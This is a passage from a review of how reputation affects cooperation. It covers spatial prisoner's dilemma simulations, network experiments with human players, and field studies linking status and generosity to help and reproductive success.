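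Under this rule, cooperators survive between b = 1.066 and b = 1.14, where they would otherwise die out. At low temptations, they take over the whole lattice, which they do not do in the version without reputation that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison. The rule also helps cooperators on small-world and random networks and, to a lesser extent, in the snowdrift game.

We can estimate by hand how much the preference for reputable neighbours helps cooperators. An average player has p = 1/2, so it picks its most reputable neighbour with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 62.5% and each of the other three with probability 12.5%, compared with 25% each without reputation. Suppose the most reputable neighbour is a cooperator whenever the player has a cooperating neighbour. On a straight front between cooperators and defectors, a defector then picks the cooperator across from it 2.5 times as often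 as before, and a cooperator picks the defector across from it half as often. For any given payoffs, the odds that the next change favours cooperation are therefore five times as high.

Under the imitation rule, a payoff lead of L multiplies these odds by exp(L/K). Five times the odds is therefore worth a payoff lead of K × ln 5, or about 1.6K. For players who all have the same p, the value on a straight front is

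K × ln[(1 + 3p)/(1 − p)]

| Situation | Odds in favour of cooperation multiplied by | Equivalent payoff lead | At K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone defector among cooperators | 2 | 0.7K | 0.35 |
| Straight front | 5 | 1.6K | 0.8 |
| Lone cooperator among defectors | 2.5 | 0.9K | 0.46 |

At b = 1.5, a settled reputation bonus must reach 3 before a lone defector falls behind its neighbours. The preference in this model is equivalent to about a tenth of that bonus at K = 0.5, which helps explain why it moves the threshold so little. This small effect also fits the public goods runs by He and colleagues, where a strong preference for copying high scorers could not sustain cooperation by itself.

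The preference becomes much stronger as p approaches 1. If every player always recognised its most reputable neighbour, a cooperator with at least one cooperating neighbour would never compare itself with a defector, and defection could not spread into a cluster of cooperators, however high the temptation to defect. Wang and colleagues exclude this case as unrealistic.

Wang and colleagues also find that the temptation at which cooperators vanish keeps rising with noise, instead of peaking at moderate noise. They suggest that reputation changes the effective network by strengthening connections between players who were not linked before. The calculation above offers a simpler explanation. The preference is worth a multiple of the noise K, so it matters more relative to payoffs as K rises.

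In their snapshots, the cooperators with the best local reputations sit at the centres of clusters, with less reputable ones along the edges. A cooperator at the edge therefore tends to compare itself with a cooperator behind it, and that comparison cannot turn it into a defector. This protection begins early in a run, when most cooperators would otherwise disappear, and halts the initial fall in their numbers.

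A former cooperator also loses its advantage sooner than under weighted-sum fitness, because only the ranking of scores matters. A player that has cooperated for 1,000 rounds and then defects once falls behind any neighbour that has cooperated throughout. But it can stay ahead of new cooperators for a long time, since one with 300 points needs 700 more rounds to catch up.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of memory by varying how much past and present behaviour contribute to a player's reputation score. When present behaviour doesn't count, cooperators die out, because everyone keeps the same starting score and choosing the most reputable neighbour is no better than choosing at random. Cooperation is highest when past and present behaviour both count.

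### Where to live

A player can also use reputation to leave a bad neighbourhood. Cong, Wu and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration*, put players on a 100 × 100 lattice and leave some cells empty, 30% in most runs. A player may first move to an empty cell among the eight around it. It then plays the weak game with its neighbours and copies whichever of them earned the most, unless it earned the most itself. Reputation does not affect this second step, so fitness is again payoff alone.

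In each round, a player keeps a fraction α of its old score and adds 1 if it cooperates. With α = 0.95, a steady cooperator approaches a score of 20. The probability of moving is

P = (own score)^γ / sum of (score)^γ over the player and its neighbours

where γ measures how sensitive players are to differences in reputation. A cooperator surrounded by defectors with scores of zero always leaves if it can. A defector with a score of zero among cooperators never does.

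High sensitivity (γ) keeps most cooperators in place. A player with a score of 19 whose only neighbour has a score of 20 moves with a probability of 37% when γ is 10 and 0.6% when γ is 100. Staying in place matters at the edges of clusters, where a cooperator that moves may land among defectors. With high α and γ, cooperators at the edges move less often relative to those inside, and clusters stay compact.

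At b = 1.2, starting from the same random arrangement, cooperators made up 27% of the final population when there was no migration. With γ = 500, they reached 52% at α = 0.5 and 71% at α = 0.95. Defectors persisted, partly as thin lines along and between the clusters. They had no reason to leave neighbours with better reputations than their own.

At higher temptations, migration can do harm:

- Below b = 4/3, it increases cooperation.
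- Between 4/3 and 3/2, the effect depends on α and γ.
- Above 3/2, cooperators die out, although some survive without migration.

The boundaries arise because players copy the highest earner without error, so the outcome can change only at values of the temptation b where a cooperator and a defector earn the same. At b = 4/3, a defector exploiting three cooperators earns as much as a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours. At b = 3/2, a defector exploiting two cooperators earns as much as a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours. Cong and colleagues explain that above b = 3/2, migration splits the few remaining clusters and makes them disappear faster.

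Players know who their current neighbours are but not who their neighbours will be after they move. In sparse populations, migration therefore breaks up clusters faster than it builds them, and cooperators die out at densities where they would have survived without moving. On a nearly full lattice, migration has little effect because hardly anyone can move. Letting players move further does not help, since a distant cell chosen at random is no more likely to have good neighbours than a nearby one.

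Cooperation rises with γ whenever players have some memory of past behaviour, and it rises sharply as soon as α exceeds zero, so movement alone does not explain the gains.

### Whom to keep as a partner

Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, let players change the network. A player either imitates a partner or replaces its least reputable partner. The replacement is either the most reputable of the player's partners' partners or a random member of the population. Reputation guides the choice of partners, and a good reputation benefits players by helping them keep and attract partners.

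Cooperation can survive under this rule, but the temptation at which it fails depends on how often players switch partners. Fu and colleagues find that for cooperation to prevail, players must switch more often when the temptation is higher or when everyone has more partners.

The payoffs in the weak game show why one would expect this. A cooperator whose k partners all cooperate earns k, and a defector with n cooperating partners earns bn. The defector earns less than the cooperator only when n is below k/b.

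| Partners at the start | Temptation | Cooperating partners a defector must lose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5 |

A defector's partners have to abandon it before too many of them copy it. A higher temptation to defect and a denser network both increase the number who must leave, so partners have to switch faster.

Fu and colleagues also found that cooperation does much less well when players switch partners without considering reputation, so switching partners is not enough on its own. Cooperation does better when players choose replacements from among their partners' partners than when they choose at random. Players who choose at random still use reputation to decide whom to drop, but the new partner may be another defector.

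*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of the wider field, describes the same process in a model with this kind of switching, where other players abandon free-riders and high, stable cooperation develops alongside a cohesive network.

This sorting does not require a network. In *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, Chen, Schick and colleagues (2012) model a population with no spatial structure. Each player samples the population and interacts only with those whose reputations fall within the player's tolerance range. A player's reputation reflects how many partners the player has just cooperated with. Cooperation increases, most strongly at moderate tolerance. Cooperators can therefore benefit from meeting one another without living in clusters, as long as another mechanism brings them together.

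### How to judge

In all of these models, cooperating earns the same credit whoever the partner is. *Second-Order Reputation Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests four rules under which the change in a player's reputation score also depends on its neighbours' reputations. A player can reach the highest score only by cooperating with reputable neighbours. All four rules produce more cooperation than clustering alone, and larger changes in the score increase it further, but these results don't show that defectors die out.

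Dong and colleagues describe top-scoring players as becoming influential in the population. Reputation therefore appears to help a player's behaviour spread, much as it does for Wang and colleagues, so Dong and colleagues' result is not clean evidence about what happens when only payoff matters.

These rules also have little effect in the usual spatial game, because a player makes the same move against every neighbour and so cannot withhold cooperation only from defectors.

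If it could, discriminators would do very well. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a discriminator on a straight front earns 2 from each of the three discriminators beside and behind it, for a total of 6. It refuses to help the defector opposite, which earns nothing. Two adjacent discriminators among defectors earn 2 each, while their other neighbours earn nothing. Discriminators need no reputation bonus in either case, provided that players know each other's reputations and do not penalise justified refusals. A lone discriminator would have no advantage, so a small group would still have to form by chance.

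*The influence of environment-based reputation on cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2024) instead varies how much a player's reputation changes. Cooperators gain more reputation when surrounded by defectors, and defectors lose more when surrounded by cooperators. The surroundings can be the player's own neighbourhood, the whole population or a mixture of the two.

Cooperation increases when the surroundings have a stronger effect. Focusing on the whole population raises the share of cooperators when temptation is low, while focusing on the neighbourhood helps them survive when it is higher. This is probably because, when most players defect, a rule based on the population average barely penalises a defector at the edge of a rare cluster, whereas a local rule penalises it heavily. However, the comparison concerns how players earn their scores and does not separate reputation's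 effect on choices from any direct effect on fitness.

### Which game to play

In the two game transition models of 2025, Yue and colleagues add reputation to payoff and Zhang and colleagues multiply payoff by reputation, so neither model belongs in the payoff-only group.

When the reputation weight is zero in the model by Yue and colleagues, the fitness formula includes only payoff, and good scores help only by giving access to the high-value game. That access does not seem to be enough to sustain good scores on the small-world network, where the average score has already collapsed by the time payoff makes up 80% of fitness, even when mixed pairs play the high-value game 90% of the time. On the lattice, the average score declines more gradually. The distribution of starting scores makes little difference on either network, whether it is uniform, normal or two-peaked.

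Reputation affects the payoffs even at zero weight. Two cooperators with full reputation scores earn 1 each in the high-value game, compared with 0.1 in the basic game when the benefit is 1.1. A defector with a full score also earns 1 from a cooperator. Among players with full scores, defecting against a cooperator therefore brings no immediate gain, and the only remaining part of the dilemma is the risk of cooperating with a defector.

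In the model by Zhang and colleagues, access to the better game depends on mutual cooperation, not reputation. With benefits of 6 and 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation falls sharply at first and then reaches 100%. Cooperation does not rise rapidly to 100% when the benefit drifts at random regardless of what the players do, so the link between cooperating and getting a better game matters more than having a variable game.

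Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result for game transitions without reputation. Under pairwise comparison, selection favours cooperation if the benefits of the two games differ by more than twice the cost. In their own simulations, a difference of more than 1.6 times the cost is enough. Reputation may account for part of the gap, but the theoretical condition concerns which behaviour is more likely to spread from a single player to the whole population, while the simulations start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

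### Sorting cooperators and spreading their behaviour

Migration and partner switching bring cooperators together, and the cooperators then earn more from their games. The rule used by Wang and colleagues changes who gets copied without changing the payoffs in any given arrangement of players, and this bias in copying produces the larger clusters. Game transitions instead raise the payoffs of cooperators who already play together.

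This difference affects whether the modeller has assumed a reward for cooperation. The copying rule builds one in, because a good score makes a player's behaviour more likely to spread regardless of the player's payoff, though the advantage is small at ordinary levels of p. Under sorting, a good score has no fixed value. In the migration model it makes a player more likely to move away, and in the partner-switching model it is useful only because other players look for reputable partners.

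The sorting models still assume that all players respond to reputation, so the simulations don't show how a preference for reputable neighbours or partners would evolve. The assumption is fairly easy to defend for partner choice, because replacing a defector with a cooperator immediately raises a player's own payoff.

The thresholds from these studies cannot be used to rank the mechanisms, because the underlying models differ. In the migration study, players copy the best earner without error, so some cooperators survive above b = 3/2 even without reputation, and migration lowers the limit for their survival to 3/2. In the copying study, players imitate with noise, and reputation raises the limit from 1.066 to 1.14. The migration model also has empty cells, which change the number of neighbours.

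Partner-switching models have no fixed network to compare with either lattice, and their outcomes depend on how quickly players change partners. The game transition models use a game in which cooperation has a real cost, so their benefits are not equivalent to the temptation in the weak game. Because of these differences, high cooperation in one of these models is not evidence that its use of reputation would work better in another.

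## Experiments with people on networks

The simulated players in the previous sections followed rules chosen by a modeller. Experimenters have since had people play the same games for real money. The participants, usually students, sit at computers, see what their neighbours did and then move again. Their choices can test whether people copy successful neighbours and whether a good reputation adds to success, both of which reputation-weighted fitness assumes. They also show how much people cooperate on a network without reputation scores, which is the baseline that reputation has to improve on.

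### Fixed networks

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) recreated Nowak and May's lattice with 169 volunteers from an engineering campus in Madrid. Each played the weak game with eight neighbours on a 13 × 13 grid. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents and exploiting a cooperator paid 10, so the temptation b was 10/7, or about 1.43. The volunteers kept the same neighbours for 47 rounds, got new ones every round for the next 60, and then had fixed neighbours again for 58.

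Cooperation began above 50%, fell for about 25 rounds, and then stayed near 20%, about the same level these people reached when their neighbours kept changing. Under the same conditions, simulated players who copied their best-scoring neighbour ended near either 0% or 100% cooperation, depending on the starting arrangement.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with the same payoffs and 1,229 people. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%, although many simulations predict that the second kind of network is especially good for cooperation.

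With four neighbours and b = 1.43, cooperators would die out under the usual noisy imitation rule, since on this lattice they survive only up to about b = 1.1. People cooperated more than that rule predicts. The lattice does not explain the extra cooperation, because cooperation also began at about 30% when the same people later played with changing neighbours. They had already played the game by then, however, which weakens the comparison.

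*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by using different people for the two conditions. Four hundred biology students played in groups of 16, each group on a 4 × 4 lattice, for 25 rounds of a game in which the benefit was three times the cost. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other 10. Cooperation started at about 70% in both conditions and declined, with no significant difference between them.

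In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) put groups of 24 people on five networks and found no significant effect of the network's shape on contributions. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, people could move around a grid, but clusters of cooperators formed only briefly before dissolving.

### When a fixed network helps

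Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most of these games did not meet the theoretical condition for cooperation to survive, which is that the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed k, the number of neighbours. In their first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds on a ring, with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when everyone's position changed each round.

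A second experiment, run online with 1,163 people, combined ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours (k). Over 15 rounds, cooperation levelled off when the ratio exceeded k and kept falling when it did not. Cooperators formed lasting clusters only in games where the ratio exceeded k, and in those games defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling the players in the same games made cooperation fall again, so a high ratio did not sustain cooperation without fixed neighbours.

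The weak game has no single cost, but the corresponding ratio is (b + 1)/(b − 1). At b = 10/7 the ratio is 5.67, enough for four neighbours but not for eight. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues therefore met the condition on their lattice and still saw cooperation fall. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) also met the condition and saw cooperation fall, with 144 people playing 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices at a ratio of 5.

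| Experiment | Neighbours | Benefit/cost or equivalent | Above k? | Result with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No | Network shape made no difference |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No | Declined, as with changing neighbours |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | No | Fell to around 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
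| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | Yes | Fell to 30–40% |
| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | 2 | 6 | Yes | Stayed high |

Rand and colleagues give little weight to Gracia-Lázaro's lattice result because it comes from a single run with high-school students, who may have experimented more than older players. That objection does not apply to the experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts, who ran nine separate groups of mostly university students.

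Random moves may explain more. A player who suddenly defects while surrounded by cooperators can break up a cluster. In the favourable games of Rand and colleagues, people in that position defected 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other games. Rand and colleagues calculate that with 5.1% random moves, the ratio must exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. Grujić and Lenaerts chose a ratio of 5, which is barely above the limit for four neighbours, so the theory would predict failure if random moves were slightly more frequent. But people may also try defecting more often because cooperation is already going badly.

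The shape of the network could matter too. On a ring where everyone has four neighbours, many of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. The triangles this creates help cooperators in simulations, but the square lattice with four neighbours lacks them. Only one of the three favourable combinations in the online experiment had four neighbours, and its benefit-to-cost ratio was 6. The evidence that fixed networks help people cooperate is therefore strongest for rings where each player has two neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio is high.

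Rand and colleagues suggest why a rule derived for simple imitators might also predict what people do. When the ratio exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to repay the whole cost of cooperating, so people who only want to avoid a loss can keep cooperating. This explanation does not fit the weak game well, because a cooperator in that game never earns less than it would if everyone defected. Participants in Madrid could therefore have kept cooperating without a loss, but most did not.

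### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

Traulsen and colleagues examined 5,760 decisions from their groups with fixed neighbours. At the start, 62% matched what a player would do by copying the best earner in their neighbourhood, and this share rose over time. They also fitted the usual imitation rule to the data and found that people were more likely to switch behaviour the more the best-earning neighbour with the other behaviour out-earned them.

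The fit also gives an estimate of about 0.83 for the noise, K, with payoffs in euros. This is roughly four times what each player in a pair gains when both cooperate instead of defecting. Simulations typically set K between 0.1 and 1 times that gain. If a lone defector earns €1.60 and a cooperator next to it earns €0.90, the cooperator switches with a probability of 70% under the fitted rule. If K were 0.5 times the gain, the cooperator would be almost certain to switch.

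People also changed behaviour when they had nobody to copy. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, based on only 45 cases. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time, based on 1,400 cases. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players with a similar amount of random choice, fixed and changing neighbours gave almost the same level of cooperation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) report in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* that people updated their behaviour in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing.

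Players have only two moves to choose from, so they can match their best-earning neighbour's move by chance. In the Madrid experiment, more than 70% of moves matched, but Grujić and colleagues found about as many matches when they kept each person's sequence of moves and shuffled people's positions on the lattice a thousand times. Nobody wrote in the questionnaire afterwards that they had copied their best-earning neighbour. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, applied the same test to the German, Madrid and Zaragoza lattice experiments and again found no significant evidence of such copying.

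All three experiments instead show a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected seldom cooperate next, and are slightly less likely to if many of their neighbours cooperated. In the final part of the Madrid experiment, people who had just cooperated were more likely than not to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had also cooperated.

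When neighbours changed every round, this response to cooperation reversed. People with fixed neighbours therefore seem to have rewarded and punished particular neighbours, which makes sense only if they will meet again. Of the 169 people in the final part, 91 were conditional cooperators, 69 defected always or mostly, and 9 cooperated always or mostly. Before the Zaragoza experiment, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* had predicted from such a mixture that the kind of network would not affect cooperation.

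Grujić and Lenaerts tested imitation more directly by showing 80 people their neighbours' moves and earnings, and another 64 only the moves. Overall cooperation was similar in the two groups. But when the payoff gap between a player and their neighbours widened by 10 points, the odds of switching rose by a factor of about 1.9 for people who could see earnings and 1.3 for those who could not. This is the best evidence that people respond to their neighbours' payoffs, although Grujić and Lenaerts allow that the response could be an emotional reaction to inequality rather than deliberate imitation.

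The response is weaker than in the simulations. On the same scale as before, it corresponds to a K of about 3.9, close to the 4.2 from Traulsen and colleagues. The agreement may be partly luck because the two formulas differ, but both values are far above those that modellers use. A higher K also weakens the effect of a reputation bonus. If a full reputation is worth B = 4 in payoff, it multiplies the odds of copying its owner by about 3,000 at K = 0.5 but by only 2.7 at K = 4.

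None of these lattice experiments displayed a reputation score, so they do not show whether people copy neighbours they admire. An experimenter could show earnings and scores side by side and estimate how strongly each affects switching. If weighted-sum fitness describes imitation correctly, the ratio of the two effects would be w/(1 − w), and researchers could estimate the reputation weight from data instead of choosing it.

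### Seeing reputations

According to *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested Nowak and Sigmund's model of image scoring and found that participants cooperated more readily with partners who had helped others. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) alternated a public goods game with rounds in which people could help one another individually. Contributions to the common pot stayed high while people expected more helping rounds and dropped when they did not. Here a good reputation was valuable because other participants rewarded it, as in the theory of indirect reciprocity.

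A partner's reputation seems to matter much less once people have experience of that partner. In *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, participants played 20 rounds with a counterpart whose reputation was good, bad or unknown. They cooperated less with counterparts who had a bad reputation, but about equally with those whose reputation was good or unknown. Whether the counterpart then played generously or exploitatively explained 18% of the variation in cooperation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 1.6% for reputation.

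*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports a similar tendency in real communities, where people favoured those in good standing and exploited those in bad standing, although the study is correlational.

People who help those with good reputations may also withhold help from everyone else, so responding to reputation does not necessarily raise cooperation overall. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated two-person dilemmas in groups of six. Some learned only the results of their own games, while others learned the results of every game in their group. The extra information did not increase cooperation.

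### Choosing partners

Reputation has more effect when people can use it to change partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, varied how often participants could change partners. Cooperation stayed high when they could do so frequently, but not when they could do so only occasionally. Participants tended to drop defectors and form links with cooperators. The simulated players of Fu and colleagues behaved similarly, and they also had to switch partners fast enough for cooperation to prevail.

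In such an experiment a defector loses partners, so the effect of knowing people's records is hard to separate from the effect of being able to leave. Gallo and Yan (2015) addressed this by letting everyone change partners and varying what participants knew. Cooperation was high when participants could see the past behaviour of the whole group. Showing them who was connected to whom did not change the overall level of cooperation.

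Cuesta and colleagues (2015) had people play on a network whose links they could change, and varied how many of each player's past moves the others could see. Longer records led to more cooperation, and cooperators kept their links for longer. Players seemed to judge one another by a weighted average of how often someone had cooperated and what they had done last. Grujić and Lenaerts cite this experiment as evidence that reputation, rather than imitation, drives cooperation on networks.

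Together with the negative result of Corten and colleagues, these experiments suggest that records and partner choice work best together. People who can choose their partners can leave someone with a bad reputation and cooperate with someone else. If their partners are fixed, they can only defect in return, which lowers cooperation further. The experiments used different games and groups, so they cannot separate the two effects precisely.

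*Know Thy Neighbor* found that when people could change partners, having to pay to learn about others could hurt cooperation.

### Paying people for their reputation

No experiment seems to have tested reputation-weighted fitness directly, by showing people a combined score of payoff and reputation and measuring whether they copy neighbours with higher scores. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020) came closest in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, where they paid some participants for their reputations. Their experiment had no lattice, no choice of partner and no higher-scoring neighbours to copy, so it corresponds to the learning models rather than the imitation models.

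In one experiment, 160 people played in groups of 20. Each person played two prisoner's dilemmas per round with randomly chosen partners. From the sixth round on, participants could send messages about one another and privately rate everyone else from 0 to 100. In half of the groups, each point of a player's average rating above 50 added 20 Hungarian forints to the player's earnings, and each point below 50 subtracted 20. In half of the groups with these rating-based payments and half of those without them, participants had a limited number of rating points to give, so they could not rate everybody highly.

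| Ratings | Cooperation, rounds 1–5 | Cooperation, round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, unpaid | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Unlimited, paid | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Limited, unpaid | 21.6% | 28.4% |
| Limited, paid | 21.1% | 32.9% |

Only the increase with limited, paid ratings was statistically significant, and in every condition cooperation later fell back to its initial level or below. Everyone's rating was still 50 when people made their choices in round 6, so the increase must have come from what people expected of the new system, not from anyone's actual reputation.

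The payment was large compared with those in the models. The best rating earned a player 2,000 forints more per round than the worst. Defecting in both games earned 1,000 forints more than cooperating if both partners defected, and 2,000 more if both cooperated. If every cooperator had a rating of 100 and every defector a rating of 0, cooperating would therefore have paid at least as well as defecting, whatever the others did. A model with settled scores would predict that cooperation spreads.

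However, a single move changed a player's average rating very little. Samu and colleagues estimate that a partner who had cooperated rated a fellow cooperator about 28 points higher than a defector. That partner was one of 19 raters, so cooperating raised the player's average by only 1.5 points, worth 30 forints per round. Defecting against the same partner would have immediately earned the player another 1,000 forints. The higher rating would have to last 33 rounds to match that, but the part of the experiment with ratings lasted only 17. Observers and gossip also affected ratings, but probably not enough to make up the difference. Simulated Q-learners face the same problem.

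Payment also made the ratings less informative when people could give unlimited points. The average rating in those groups rose to 68, and ratings had less influence on whom people cooperated with. If nearly everyone has a high score, the reputation term is nearly the same for cooperators and defectors and cannot favour either. Over the whole experiment, only the groups with limited, paid ratings showed a significant correlation (0.38) between how much a person cooperated and how much others cooperated with that person.

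The ratings resembled the simple scores in the spatial models. Cooperating raised a player's rating and defecting lowered it, and the opponent's reputation made little difference. The more stable rules of indirect reciprocity require people to excuse a justified refusal to cooperate, but participants hardly did so. They may have found it hard to keep track, since they knew one another only by number and had to remember the conduct of up to 19 people.

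## Field studies of reputation, status and reproduction

Samu and colleagues paid their participants for good ratings. Outside the laboratory, a good reputation can raise fitness only if other people respond to it. Anthropologists studying small communities have found that men of high standing tend to have somewhat more surviving children, and that people who share food or work for the community tend to get more help. The evidence that cooperation itself leads to more children is much weaker.

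In biology, fitness usually means the number of surviving children, whereas in the imitation models it means how readily others copy a player's behaviour. The two can differ, since a childless teacher may have hundreds of imitators. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, note that where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, people who invest in status have reason to have fewer children. Extra children spread cooperation only if they grow up to behave like their parents.

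### Status and surviving children

Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, herders and farmers. The overall correlation between a man's status and his reproductive success was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), so status accounted for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success between men. In other primates, the correlation between male rank and mating success is about 0.66 (0.80 on the transformed scale used for pooling).

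The studies measured reproductive success in various ways, from the number of wives to the death rate of children. When the measure was the number of surviving children, its association with status was about 0.30 in polygynous societies and 0.19 in monogamous ones. The association hardly differed between foragers and farmers.

However, status in this analysis means physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. None of these measures how often a man cooperated. Wealth would count as payoff in the models, so the correlation mixes payoff with reputation, which weighted-sum fitness treats as separate terms. Violence can also bring status. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, although Waorani warriors did not.

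*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of research among the Tsimane of Bolivia, distinguishes dominance, the ability to win fights, from prestige, the respect gained through expertise or character. Both kinds of status are associated with more children within marriage for a man's age and with more extramarital affairs, but only prestige is associated with fewer deaths among his children. High-status men have more support from allies but do not receive more food from others. According to UC Santa Barbara's summary of the main study, allies and a younger wife are the most important links between status and surviving children.

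Status can matter even where nobody accumulates wealth. *Polygyny without wealth* (2015) found that among BaYaka foragers, a man's popularity in gift games predicted whether he had more than one wife. A popular man is one whom others favour, though he may not be especially generous.

### Help for people who share

In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) measured generosity among the Ache, who forage and farm in Paraguay, by recording 380 distributions of food in a settlement of 117 people. They also asked adults which people had fed them the last time they were too sick or hurt to get up. The 39 adults who recalled such an episode had received food from 2.4 people on average. Those who usually gave away a larger share of what they produced had received more food, from more people.

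How much help people received when ill depended more on the share of their production they gave away than on the amount. Three people who produced a lot but gave away a smaller share gave others an average of 43 kg during the study. Twelve who produced little but gave nearly all of it away gave only 10 kg, yet received more help.

The median person gave away 87% of their food, but the median family gave only 50% to other families, so much of the individual giving probably stayed within the household. Generosity between families predicted help less strongly than individual generosity did. The timing is also a problem, because many of the illnesses came before the food records. Gurven and colleagues could not rule out that people shared more because they expected to need help.

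They also could not tell whether the help outweighed what generous people gave up by sharing. A preliminary health survey found that Ache adults were sick on about 6.5% of days. If a generous person gives up one extra unit of food on every healthy day, the extra help on each sick day must be worth about 14 units to make up for it. Food is worth more to someone who cannot get any, and generosity may bring other benefits, so sharing could still leave the giver better off.

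*Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk* (2016) reports a field experiment in Siberia in which the game assigned losses to players. Players shared mostly with those who had suffered a loss, and gave more to those who had contributed more to group production. This supports the Ache result, although players still chose how much to contribute.

In *Collective Action, Reputation, and Social Support Networks in the Andes*, Lyle (2013) traced the same links further, from cooperation to reputation, help and health. The 24 households of Pucucanchita, a herding community in southern Peru, share work on communal herds, gardens and buildings, and nobody punishes those who stay away. Lyle estimated each household's hours of communal work over two years and asked 32 adults whom they considered the most reliable, hardworking, respected, influential and generous. Lyle and Eric Alden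 Smith (2014) published findings from the community in *The reputational and social network benefits of prosociality in an Andean community*.

| Link in Lyle's data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hours of communal work and total reputation | 0.83 |
| Hours of communal work and respect | 0.68 |
| Total reputation and number of households giving farm help or advice | 0.76 |
| Number of helping households and illness symptoms per person | −0.39 |

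The first correlation is partly built into the measure, because two of the five questions asked about communal work. The link with respect is better evidence that cooperating earns esteem. With hours of work held constant, reputation also predicted how many households gave help, so neighbours seem to respond to more than the work itself.

Causation could still run the other way, since a healthy household with many helpers can more easily spare someone for communal work. All of these correlations also come from only 24 households. The link to health is the least certain. Lyle writes that the full model explains 60% of the variation in illness, but its F value corresponds to only about a third. Lyle also measured symptoms rather than the number of surviving children.

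Generosity does not always improve a reputation. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021) reviews cases in which generous people lose standing because observers suspect a selfish motive or feel that the generosity harms them. In one of the four Colombian communities studied in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, people with a wide reputation for generosity were more likely to be punished. In two others, many of the people widely rated as generous were also widely rated as selfish. A single score that rises with every cooperative act cannot represent such disagreements.

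A good reputation may not bring new friends. *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship* (2025) found no such reward in students' social networks, but generous and selfish students tended to avoid one another. This sorting could help cooperators meet one another even without a bonus for reputation.

### Turtle hunters and their children

The largest reproductive advantage in these studies was found on Mer, an island in Australia's Torres Strait. Meriam men hunt turtles at sea and give the whole catch to public feasts, although in the nesting season they also hunt for household use. Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird (2003), in *The benefits of costly signaling*, surveyed every household and estimated how many surviving children men would have by the age of 50.

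| Group of Meriam men | Turtle hunters | Men who do not hunt turtles |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Men who collect nesting turtles | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Men named as the best fishermen | 4.9 | 1.0 |

*Estimated surviving children by age 50, from Smith and colleagues.*

On Mer, hunters were on course to have about 2.4 times as many children as other men. Family background does not seem to explain the gap, because 17 hunters had an average of 3.1 surviving children while their non-hunting brothers had 1.2. *Can Persistence Hunting Signal Male Quality?* points out that hunters in general might owe such an advantage either to their status or to the food they obtain. Food is an unlikely explanation on Mer, where hunters keep little or none of the meat.

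Gratitude for the meat does not explain the advantage either. Islanders also collect nesting turtles from the beach, which supplies more meat to more people than hunting does. Once Smith and colleagues accounted for hunting, men who collected turtles had no significant reproductive advantage. They argue that hunting shows strength, knowledge and leadership in a way that is hard to fake, whereas anyone can collect turtles.

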